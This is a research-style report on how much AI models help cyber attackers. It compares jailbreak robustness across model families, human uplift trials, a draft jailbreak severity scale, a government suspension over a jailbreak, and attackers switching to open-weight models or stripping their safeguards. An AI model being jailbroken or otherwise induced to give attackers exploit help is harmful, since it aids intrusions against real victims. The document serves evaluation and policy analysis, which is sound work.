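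The true cost could be far higher, or there could be no universal jailbreaks to find. The pool contains more than 100 million possible combinations, so finding none in 1,000 random draws is compatible with anything from zero to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks, or just under 3 in 1,000 combinations. The cost is also an expected value, so a lucky attacker could spend much less.

The size of the search largely determines the bound. In FAR.AI's results, Grok 4.5 in biology and Claude Fable 5 in every domain have the same bound of $14,200 because the testers found nothing in either case. This doesn't mean the two models are equally secure. If FAR.AI doubled the number of candidates and again found nothing, the bound would roughly double without any change to the models.

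The bound also doesn't apply to attackers who use other methods. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be more powerful but are often more complex and expensive. The organisation deliberately did not set the hardest possible test, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution podcast's interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave.

Harder tests have produced less reassuring results. Xander Davies of AISI reports that its testers eventually broke every frontier model they tried. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies measures robustness by how long the testers needed. Over six months, that time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. Testers needed about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributes the improvement to engineering effort. Model capability accounted for only about 10% of the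 variation in resistance.

These results may not apply to Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they are a good reason not to treat FAR.AI's zeros as proof of security. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, though at the end of June it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as developers release new models. The security company F5 already includes several in its live *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which rank Claude Sonnet 5 first with a score of 98.00 and Grok 4.7 third with 93.31, followed by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. Third and fifth place are only 0.26 points apart, so the order of those three models means little. Claude Fable 5.1 is seventh. Grok's high place may mean that xAI has improved its safeguards since Grok 4.5, or it may reflect a difference between the tests, because F5's ranking covers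 general security and not cyber misuse specifically.

### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

All four models in FAR.AI's comparison are closed-weight. In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In simulated attacks, they got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

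Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's free one, and it chose the attacks. Even if it didn't intend to favour Claude, its testers were likely to find Claude harder to break, because a developer trains its safeguards on the kinds of attack its own testers know about. As in the refusal tests of open-weight models, the comparison was also between a model with classifiers around it and one with little protection beyond its own refusals.

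Independent evidence supports Anthropic's claim about Claude fairly well. FAR.AI chose its own jailbreaks and tested every model with the same set, and Claude Fable 5 withstood all of them. FAR.AI has some ties to the industry because it tests unreleased models for many developers, but it has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over Google or xAI.

The independent evidence on Z.ai's models is more mixed. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed-weight ones, which fits Anthropic's result. But GLM-5.2, the previous version, refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests even with a public jailbreak. CAISI called it moderately robust to such jailbreaks and possibly more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

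The two results may both be right. Z.ai could have weakened its safeguards between versions, and the tests may have asked for different things. GLM-5.2 had already built exploits for CAISI without any jailbreak when nobody stated a malicious purpose. The model's safeguards would fail nearly every time on a test of similar tasks but look quite strict on a test of openly malicious requests. Anthropic's range of 64% to 100% is therefore believable for GLM-5.3, but it does not establish a general failure rate for Z.ai's models, let alone for all open-weight models.

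Attackers who download GLM-5.2's weights can also get around its safeguards by means other than prompting, so CAISI treats its prompt-based results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### Whether the answers are useful

A jailbreak can get a model to answer a request without making the answer useful. To test for this, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model, kept the most effective one, and measured what share of the relevant keywords for each request appeared in the model's answer. With GLM-5.2, the best jailbreak tended to make answers to malicious cyber requests less detailed. CAISI often saw the same effect with sensitive biology questions.

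A jailbreak can make a model answer more harmful requests while giving the attacker useful help with fewer of them. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 20% of harmful requests when asked directly, and 80% of those answers are useful, so the attacker gets useful help with 16% of requests. A jailbreak raises the share of requests answered to 60%, but only 20% of those answers are useful, so the attacker gets useful help with 12%. Counting only answers would make the jailbreak seem to triple the model's helpfulness to attackers.

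CAISI used public jailbreaks, which developers can study and train against. A private jailbreak might cost the attacker less detail.

FAR.AI's success counts are less likely to include useless answers, because its grader counted an answer only if it was relevant and specific enough to act on. But FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so its counts don't show how much they would have helped an attacker. Timm and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that jailbreaks can make a model less capable, but they cite newer research in which this penalty disappeared as models improved, and conclude that developers shouldn't rely on it. CAISI's result for GLM-5.2, a fairly capable model, suggests that the penalty has not disappeared everywhere. Comparing jailbroken answers with those of the same model without safeguards would show more clearly how much help a jailbreak recovers.

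### Longer conversations and different settings

A model's ranking also depends on how long the tester keeps talking to it. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and then with longer conversations, and its *Proprietary Problems* reports how often the attacks succeeded. The tests covered harmful requests in general, so the figures are not rates for cyber misuse, but they show how much the testing method matters.

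| Model | Success of single prompts | Success of longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Lowest of the 15 models | 2.19% | 7.89% |
| Highest of the 15 models | 64.91% | 88.30% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate on single prompts, with GPT-5.4 almost tied. In longer conversations, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on Opus 4.5, whose rate was 11.16%. Another model had the lowest rate there, at 7.89%.

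Other models changed much more. Compared with single prompts, longer conversations raised the attack success rate by over 54 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and by a similar amount for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. They lowered it for all three of Amazon's Nova models. The two rates were more than 15 points apart for 8 of the 15 models, so single-prompt results alone are a poor guide to how most of these models behave in a conversation.

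The reasoning setting, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers, made almost as much difference. Turning it on lowered the success rate of attacks in longer conversations with Grok 4.1 Fast by about 45 percentage points. This result covers only one model, so reasoning may not protect others equally well. Cisco points out that users of a product may not know which settings its provider chose.

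FAR.AI's test mainly used fixed prompts, with at most a fixed follow-up, so it resembles Cisco's single-prompt test more than Cisco's longer conversations. It could have missed weaknesses in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that appear only when an attacker responds to the model's answers. The two comparisons partly agree, although they used different model versions. Earlier Gemini and Grok models did badly in Cisco's longer conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 did comparatively well. GPT-5.4's rate of nearly 25% is harder to reconcile with the perfect record of OpenAI's models in FAR.AI's test. OpenAI may have improved its safeguards since then, or it may have stricter safeguards for dangerous domains such as cyber and biology than for the general topics that Cisco included.

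### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ in how much they recover, so knowing only that someone has jailbroken a model reveals little about the danger. In summer 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

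The rating combines scores on four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The highest score requires output at the level of a domain expert, or help that speeds up experts significantly, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack the jailbreak works for. One that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
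- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted person has kept confidential, gets zero.

The evaluators add up the scores to get a provisional level. They cannot lower this level, but they can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists. If the score for capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

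Anthropic illustrates the gate with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the output is the same but the gain is zero, because the flaw is famous and every vulnerability scanner detects it.

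Capability gain is thus close to marginal uplift, and a rating is valid only for the date it is made. This approach avoids panic over jailbreaks that reveal what any attacker could look up, but, like marginal uplift, it depends on which model is counted first. Suppose two developers' models can both be jailbroken to find the same dangerous flaw, and no other tool can find it. Each developer could point to the other's model and rate its own jailbreak CJS-0, although attackers would have gained a great deal from the two models together. To prevent this, the baseline should include another model's help only if attackers can get that help despite the model's safeguards.

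The scale may also underrate help for beginners. Anthropic wants capability gain to reflect whether the output is useful to experts "and not only novices". A jailbreak that let thousands of unskilled people carry out attacks that experts find routine could score low on this criterion, even though it might cause more total harm than one that helped a few experts work faster. Evaluators could raise the level at their discretion, but applying the formula alone would not raise it.

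### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 showed why developers and governments might want a common scale. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) notes that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff.

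Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. In a statement that day, it said the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the national security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026). The order did not affect Anthropic's other models.

The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then checked whether less capable models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

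If that is right, the jailbreak provided no capability gain and would rate CJS-0 on the draft scale. The order would also have withheld very little from foreign attackers, because they could have used Opus 4.8, which stayed online, or Kimi K2.7, from a Beijing company.

There is reason to be cautious about this conclusion, because Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in it and published the scale only after the dispute. Anthropic also did not describe in its post how it prompted the weaker models. A model can confirm a vulnerability much more easily if it has been told where to look, so the comparison is fair only if all the models received the same information.

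A government might also worry more about what else the jailbreak could unlock than about what Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic's comparison covers the vulnerabilities in the report. To rule out a larger danger, testers would have to try the same jailbreak on problems that only a model as capable as Mythos 5 can solve. Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak exposed no such capability.

SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that Anthropic publicly disputed the government's description of the jailbreak's severity, while the White House AI adviser David Sacks blamed the company for declining to fix the problem on the government's terms. The disagreement was therefore partly about who decides what counts as a fix. Despite disputing the severity, Anthropic later trained its new classifier against the technique.

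On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organisations, including critical infrastructure operators, federal agencies and cyber defence firms. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic's account is right, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that were in place when it imposed the controls. However, only Anthropic's account of the assessment is public, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

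Outside researchers have similar disputes with developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave reports that companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but contest their severity, decide when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Among frontier developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google and xAI, whose models FAR.AI broke most easily, did not. Anthropic now accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. A shared scale would give researchers and developers the same terms for arguing about such reports, but as long as the developer assigns the score, it also decides how urgent the problem is.

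## How much people gained in controlled trials

Whether or not a model is jailbroken, its answers help an attacker only if the attacker can use them. Controlled trials test this by having similar people attempt the same kind of attack with and without a model. Most of the public evidence on hacking comes from four trials. Three used models from 2024 or 2025 and found small or uncertain gains, while the fourth used a 2026 model as a coding agent and found a large gain. None of their main results compares users of different model families.

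### Meta's 2024 trial

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) measured how much Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 405B helped 62 Meta employees carry out practice attacks. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Everyone spent an hour on one attack without the model, then an hour on a different one of similar difficulty with it. The non-experts completed 22% more stages with the model and the experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. None of the non-experts finished a whole attack.

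Everyone used the model second, so they could apply what they had learned in the first hour, which would exaggerate the model's benefit. But some sessions may have run into scheduled meetings, which would make the benefit look smaller. If half the participants had used the model first, these effects would have roughly cancelled out.

### The RAND trial

The RAND trial, which AISI commissioned to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers, compared separate groups instead. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people three attack chains, each a series of questions leading through an attack from start to finish. The chains covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Participants had eight hours, and only half could use AI models, which they used as chatbots. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's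 Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The gains of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants came on the easiest chain, and the completion estimates were generally too uncertain to rule out chance.

An 18-point gain can easily fall short of statistical significance in a trial of this size. In an invented example, 40 novices work with AI and 40 without, and 38% and 20% succeed, respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the gain then runs from slightly below zero to about 37 points. Such a result is compatible with both no benefit and a very large one, so RAND's trial does not show that the models gave no uplift.

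The harder chains are also a limited measure of uplift, because when almost everyone in both groups fails, the measured uplift is close to zero even if AI helped people get much further into the attack. They do show that these models, used as chatbots, were rarely enough to get non-experts through a difficult attack in eight hours.

Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant either. Comparing only finishers could also understate the gain in speed, because if AI helped some weaker participants finish, the AI group's finishers would be less skilled on average.

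Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If they are right, the main effect of these models may have been to keep people trying who would otherwise have given up early. That could increase the number of attackers without making any of them very skilled.

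Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those, about 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the refusals made participants less efficient. The trial doesn't show how many more attacks would have succeeded without the refusals, because participants who got further may have asked for more sensitive help and so been refused more often. Measuring that effect would require giving some participants the same models without safeguards.

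RAND's own follow-up soon made the trial's results out of date. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set for less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck. At least one result was easier to get than it should have been, because a model saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on the target.

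The follow-up used newer models and ran them as agents that execute commands themselves, whereas the trial's participants had to carry out a chatbot's advice. The improvement is therefore not purely a measure of better models. No novices took part in the follow-up, but Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same, which is reasonable given how simple the prompts were.

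### Why the RAND trial cannot rank model families

RAND's headline results pool the five models. Comparing results for each model would be fair only if participants had been randomly assigned to them. Suppose experienced chatbot users prefer model A and beginners prefer model B, but whichever model they use, experienced users succeed 50% of the time and beginners 20%. Model A would then appear 30 percentage points better, although the two are equally useful.

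Randomly deciding who gets AI makes the AI group similar to the control group, but the users of one model may still differ from the users of another. If participants can switch between models, it also becomes unclear which model contributed to a success.

The groups would be too small to compare models reliably in any case. About 78 people had access to AI, or roughly 16 per model if the split was even, and dividing them by skill would make the groups smaller still. If 5 of 16 people succeeded with a model, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 56%. Release dates would also complicate the comparison, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 was about six months older than GPT-5.

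### Novices with code from language models

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied unskilled attackers who look for easy opportunities, known in the security field as script kiddies. The researchers wrote eight tasks that such an attacker might realistically attempt, divided each into steps, and had experts check that the steps were feasible.

The researchers first tested 10 models from four families without human participants. Most produced working code, and the code from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini was closest to ready for use. The models rarely refused when the requests came one step at a time. This part of the study compares model families, but it measures the quality of the models' output, not what people achieved with it.

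In the second part, 38 novices made 101 attempts, and those with code from language models got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 1.71 steps, so the code probably helped, but the benefit could have been anywhere from trivial to nearly two steps. The value of an extra step also depends on which step it is, since an attacker who gets one step further and then stops may have gained nothing.

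A second, less conclusive analysis estimated the probability that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, where 0.5 means no difference. The estimate was 0.59, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.72, which includes 0.5. Che and colleagues attribute this to having only eight tasks. The group with the code completed more steps on seven of the eight. If the code made no difference and each task were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

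Among participants who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. This fits RAND's larger estimates for novices. But if the researchers ranked people by how they did without the code, part of the improvement would have happened anyway, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time.

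### Experienced testers with an agent

Yu and colleagues found much larger gains in their eight-hour study of 40 penetration testers, half of whom had Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In each group, 13 of the 20 testers had sustained or extensive experience of penetration testing.

| Measure | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
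| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Average number of machines with a finding | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Testers with a finding on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

In 18 of the 20 matched pairs, the tester with the model scored higher and had more findings. A result this one-sided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. Most of the difference in scores came from serious findings.

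All 40 testers broke into the outer part, so reaching the internal network is the closest measure to a successful attack. Of the 20 testers with the model, 65% reached it, compared with 15% of the 20 without it, an uplift of 50 percentage points. The 95% interval for that uplift is roughly 24 to 76 points, ignoring the matching. The model's usage fees were around $7.50 per person, about 5% of what each tester was paid.

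The model helped some testers more than others, and it didn't replace skill. A tester without the model got the highest score in the study, 158, while the best score with it was 135. Testers without the model also made 16 distinct findings that nobody with the model made, and 11 of those were serious.

When the model ran alone, it scored 76, above the average for people working with it, so human involvement seems to have added nothing to the score. However, the model kept working on one system and never reached the internal network. One tester redirected it from that same system to a more promising one. When the model reported that it had exhausted its options, another tester asked it to look further and got into the internal network. A third accepted a similar assessment and stopped. The useful skill in these cases was judging when to overrule the model, which is quite different from knowing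 how to word a jailbreak.

Yu and colleagues also found that people using the same model setup tend to follow similar attack paths. Of the 13 testers who reached the internal network with the model, 12 got in through the same entry point. Two testers without the model got in by another route, which none of the model's users exploited successfully. That route was tried in only one model-assisted attempt, because the tester had explicitly suggested it.

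This convergence makes it hard to compare model families. If a model usually takes the same path, its result on one network depends heavily on whether that path is open. Another family might do much better or worse because it usually starts from a different entry point. Adding participants would not fix this, because they would mostly repeat the same path, so a fair comparison needs several different networks.

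The testers with the model also went outside the permitted scope far more often. Fifteen of them did so at least once, for a total of 505 actions, compared with two of the others, for a total of 8. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505 actions. A criminal has no permitted scope, so this would not count against the model as it does in professional testing, but touching many extra systems could make an intrusion easier to notice.

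### Reading the trials together

| Trial | Participants | Help from models | Main result | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 62 Meta employees | Llama 3 405B as a chatbot | Non-experts completed 22% more stages, experts 6% fewer | No |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical people | Five 2025 models as chatbots | Completion of the easiest chain rose by 18 points for novices and 5 for technical people | Generally not |
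| Che and colleagues | 38 novices | Code from mid-2025 models | 0.88 more steps | Yes in one analysis, no in another |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 penetration testers | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as an agent | Average score rose from 26.75 to 65.95 | Yes |

The results became stronger over time, but the four trials cannot show how much each of several changes contributed. Better models are the obvious explanation, since models clearly improved in the capability tests, but the latest trial also used an agent and recruited experienced testers. It also gave points for every finding, which makes a benefit easier to detect than counting only completed attacks.

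The studies also differ on who gains most. RAND estimated larger gains for novices, and Che and colleagues found the largest gains among weaker performers. Yet Meta's non-experts gained too little to rule out chance, and trained professionals had the largest gain in any of the trials. Both patterns could be real, because a chatbot may mainly teach beginners things that experts already know, while an agent may also save experts a lot of work. Nobody has tested this by giving novices and experts the same agent on the same network.

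Refusals may explain part of the difference between the results of the two 2026 trials, RAND's and Yu and colleagues'. Half of the AI users in RAND's trial met refusals. Yu and colleagues did the most to avoid them, by choosing a model that rarely interrupts authorised work, and found the largest gain, as one would expect if safeguards reduce uplift. But the two trials differed in too many other ways for this to be more than weak evidence.

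All four trials used practice targets. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run human uplift studies. One of them, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if the tasks aren't realistic, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Defenders would probably lower success rates both with and without AI, so it is hard to predict how the uplift would change. It could shrink if models work quickly but are easy to detect, or grow if they help attackers react faster.

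The participants were also stand-ins for criminals, with assigned tasks and a fixed time limit, whereas a real criminal can spend weeks looking for an easy victim. Another expert warned that finding no uplift on one path to an attack does not rule out uplift on paths that a study leaves out.

### Separating family, safeguards and prompting skill

A trial comparing model families would have to assign people at random to models released at about the same time, with the same tools and spending limit, and include a group without AI. Trials in other fields show that having a separate group for each model is feasible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one of which reported uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Those ratios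 were descriptive, with no test of whether chance could explain the difference, and both models belong to the same family.

Some people in each family's group would use the ordinary deployment and others a version without safeguards, to separate the effect of safeguards from that of capability. Anthropic's 2024 weapons trial with 30 experts similarly used both the ordinary Claude 3 and a version trained only to be helpful, and found no significant uplift. The unrestricted version also gives an upper limit on what a jailbreak could recover, so the researchers would not have to teach volunteers to jailbreak. Only the developer can supply such a version of a closed-weight model, but AISI and CAISI already get such access for their capability tests.

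Skill with AI is harder to isolate because participants bring it with them. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that a complete beginner might show little uplift now but succeed after six months of practice with AI tools. Researchers can measure this skill beforehand and balance it across the groups. They can also train a randomly chosen half of the participants in the ordinary use of AI tools. The following invented success rates illustrate what researchers could learn about one family from such training.

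| Invented case | Untrained users | Trained users | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Safeguards on | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

The safeguards take 20 points away from untrained users but only 10 from trained ones. Training adds 5 points even when there are no safeguards, so that much comes from using the model better in general. The rest of its effect with safeguards on is

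(35 − 20) − (45 − 40) = 10 points,

which comes from getting more help in spite of the safeguards. Repeating the calculation for each family would show whose safeguards depend most on the user being unskilled. A trial without the top row would credit all 15 points to skill at getting past safeguards.

The models must also stay the same throughout the trial. While the team was still designing its study, the cybersecurity researcher in the interviews noticed many more refusals from what was supposed to be the same model, and could no longer get the earlier version. Over a three-month trial, a change like that could make one model family look worse only because more of its users took part after the update. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study.

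Participants can also spoil the comparison. Someone in the control group can easily use a chatbot in secret, and someone whose assigned model refuses can ask another one. The experts proposed locked-down laptops, monitoring, and letting participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they broke the rules. People who know they are using a famous model may also try harder or trust it more. Participants will know when they are using AI, but researchers could put every model behind the same plain interface to hide which one it is.

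Sample size is the largest obstacle. If 30% of people succeed with one family and 40% with another, a trial needs about 350 people per family to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Comparing three families would take about 1,050 people and roughly $160,000 in payments at Yu and colleagues' rate. The studies the 16 experts discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

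Researchers need fewer participants if each one tries several models in random order, on a different network each time. This removes much of the variation between people from the comparison, and the random order addresses the learning problem in Meta's trial. Counting completed steps as well as completed attacks also gives more information from each attempt. But at eight hours per attempt, each participant would need several days, and skills learned with one model could carry over to the next.

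The other obstacle is time. RAND's trial began in September 2025, and when its results came out in May 2026, a newer agent could already solve every challenge. A larger trial would probably take even longer. The experts suggested having AI agents try the tasks first, so that researchers can find broken or trivial ones before paying people to attempt them.

A smaller trial could still answer part of the question. If it tested two model families, each with and without safeguards, 700 people plus a control group would be enough to detect a 10-point difference between the families or a 10-point effect of safeguards, because every participant counts towards both comparisons. Detecting a 10-point difference between the families in the effect of safeguards would take about four times as many people.

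## Open-weight models and switching after a refusal

Participants in those trials mostly used the models the researchers gave them. A criminal who gets a refusal can try another company's model, so the effect of one developer's safeguards depends on what else the attacker can use.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes a race between three outcomes after a model refuses an attacker. The attacker may give up or settle for something less severe, security staff may notice the attacker's activity, or the attacker may find a model that complies. FAR.AI expects most attackers to try several models, and concludes that everyone's security depends greatly on the available frontier models with the weakest safeguards.

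Strict safeguards on one model can reduce the help attackers get even when another capable model is easy to misuse. Suppose a model refuses 100 attackers. Thirty give up, ten lose their accounts before getting any help, and sixty switch to a model that provides two thirds as much help. Together, they get 0.6 × 2/3 = 40% of the help they wanted, so the safeguards withhold 60% of it even though most of the attackers switched. If all 100 had switched to an equally capable model, the safeguards would have withheld nothing.

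Nobody knows the real proportions. The argument also has to account for capability, because an attacker gains little from a model that is easy to jailbreak but can't do the work. The risk comes from the most capable model whose safeguards the attacker can get past, which may differ between beginners and experts.

### What switching costs

The capability an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model fell sharply in August 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The scores in the table come from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. ExploitGym is a timed test of developing attacks, with 869 tasks.

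| Model | Who can use it | ExploitBench | ExploitGym tasks solved in 2 hours / 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted organisations | 78.0% | 181 / 247 |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, from late August | 54.4% | 105 / 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, with safeguards | 40.0% | 80 / 120 |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone | 32.2% | 36 / 70 |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone | 24.4% | 29 / 39 |

Someone who had to use GLM-5.2 instead of Mythos 5 got less than a third of the ExploitBench score. GLM-5.3 reached more than two thirds of Mythos 5's score, but on ExploitGym it solved only about half as many tasks as Mythos 5 in six hours.

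GLM-5.3 also overtook Opus 4.8, the model that answers when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request. Until August, Opus 4.8 was better at building exploits than any open-weight model in the table. After that, an attacker whose request was flagged could get more capable help by switching to GLM-5.3.

Z.ai had a commercial reason to publish flattering scores, but a test by Anthropic, a competitor, puts GLM-5.3 even closer to the restricted models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's analysis, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance.

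Attackers lost more capability by switching to an open-weight model when they wanted to carry out a long attack. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, according to AsiaOne. The two sets of scenarios differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 on long attacks, but it failed on the range that GPT-6.2 Astra solved every time. Safeguards on the newest models therefore still block some capability that attackers cannot get from an open-weight model.

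Switching models can save money. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task on a general index of work tasks, compared with $2.34 for Claude Opus 5. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, cost roughly half as much to run as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Those prices are for using the model on someone else's computers. Running it privately is much harder because GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) calls the hardware hurdle brutal and puts the minimum at 217 GB. That is about 2.3 bits per parameter, so the figure must refer to a heavily compressed copy, which would probably perform somewhat worse than the original.

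An attacker can avoid the hardware cost by using a company that hosts the model, as AISI did for its July tests. But the host can monitor customers and close accounts, which brings back some of the risk of being noticed. Running the model privately costs far more, which a well-funded group can afford more easily than a lone beginner.

Switching requires little new skill, because agent software often works with several models, so an attacker can change the model and keep using a familiar tool. Yu and colleagues' testers used Anthropic's Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, and Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code for its own cyber tests. Attackers also have many models to choose from. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models with open weights.

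Of the drawbacks of switching models, the risk of being noticed depends most on the attacker's choices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate, so an attacker who tries Claude first may attract attention before switching. An attacker who starts with a private copy of an open-weight model never appears in Anthropic's records, so the number of disrupted operations is little help in estimating how many attackers used other models.

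FAR.AI's argument was too strong for July 2026, when the best open-weight models were far behind at building exploits. Since late August, it has been much closer to the truth for that task. For the hardest long attacks, an attacker still loses a lot of capability by switching to an open-weight model, at least until those models catch up again.

### What changes when a developer releases weights

A developer that controls access to its model can change the safeguards for every user at any time, as Anthropic did when it replaced Fable 5's classifier. A developer cannot do this for copies that other people have downloaded.

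According to AISI, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness, control who has access, and withdraw the model. Anyone with a copy can share it and run it on private, unmonitored systems. Trained refusals stay in the model, but AISI says people with the weights can often reverse them easily. CAISI also warns that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks.

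Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, a rough, second-hand figure from a personal blog. Many attackers would not need to remove the safeguards, because GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests.

Recalling the model is also impractical because so many copies have been distributed. Z.ai's model card shows 410,074 downloads in one month. Some of those are repeat or automated, and most of the people downloading it are probably ordinary developers, but a single remaining copy is enough to spread the model again. The licence offers little protection either, because criminals are much less likely to follow it than law-abiding companies are.

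Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training can limit misuse even after release, because every copy starts without it. Moonshot tried a partial version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. The approach also deprives defenders of the skills it withholds from attackers.

Private copies also have advantages. AISI notes that users can keep their data to themselves, adapt the model to a particular task, and rely on a version that nobody else can change or discontinue. AISI uses open weights in some of its own safety research. Privacy can matter a great deal to a security team because the logs from a break-in may contain passwords and customers' data.

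### The release of GLM-5.3

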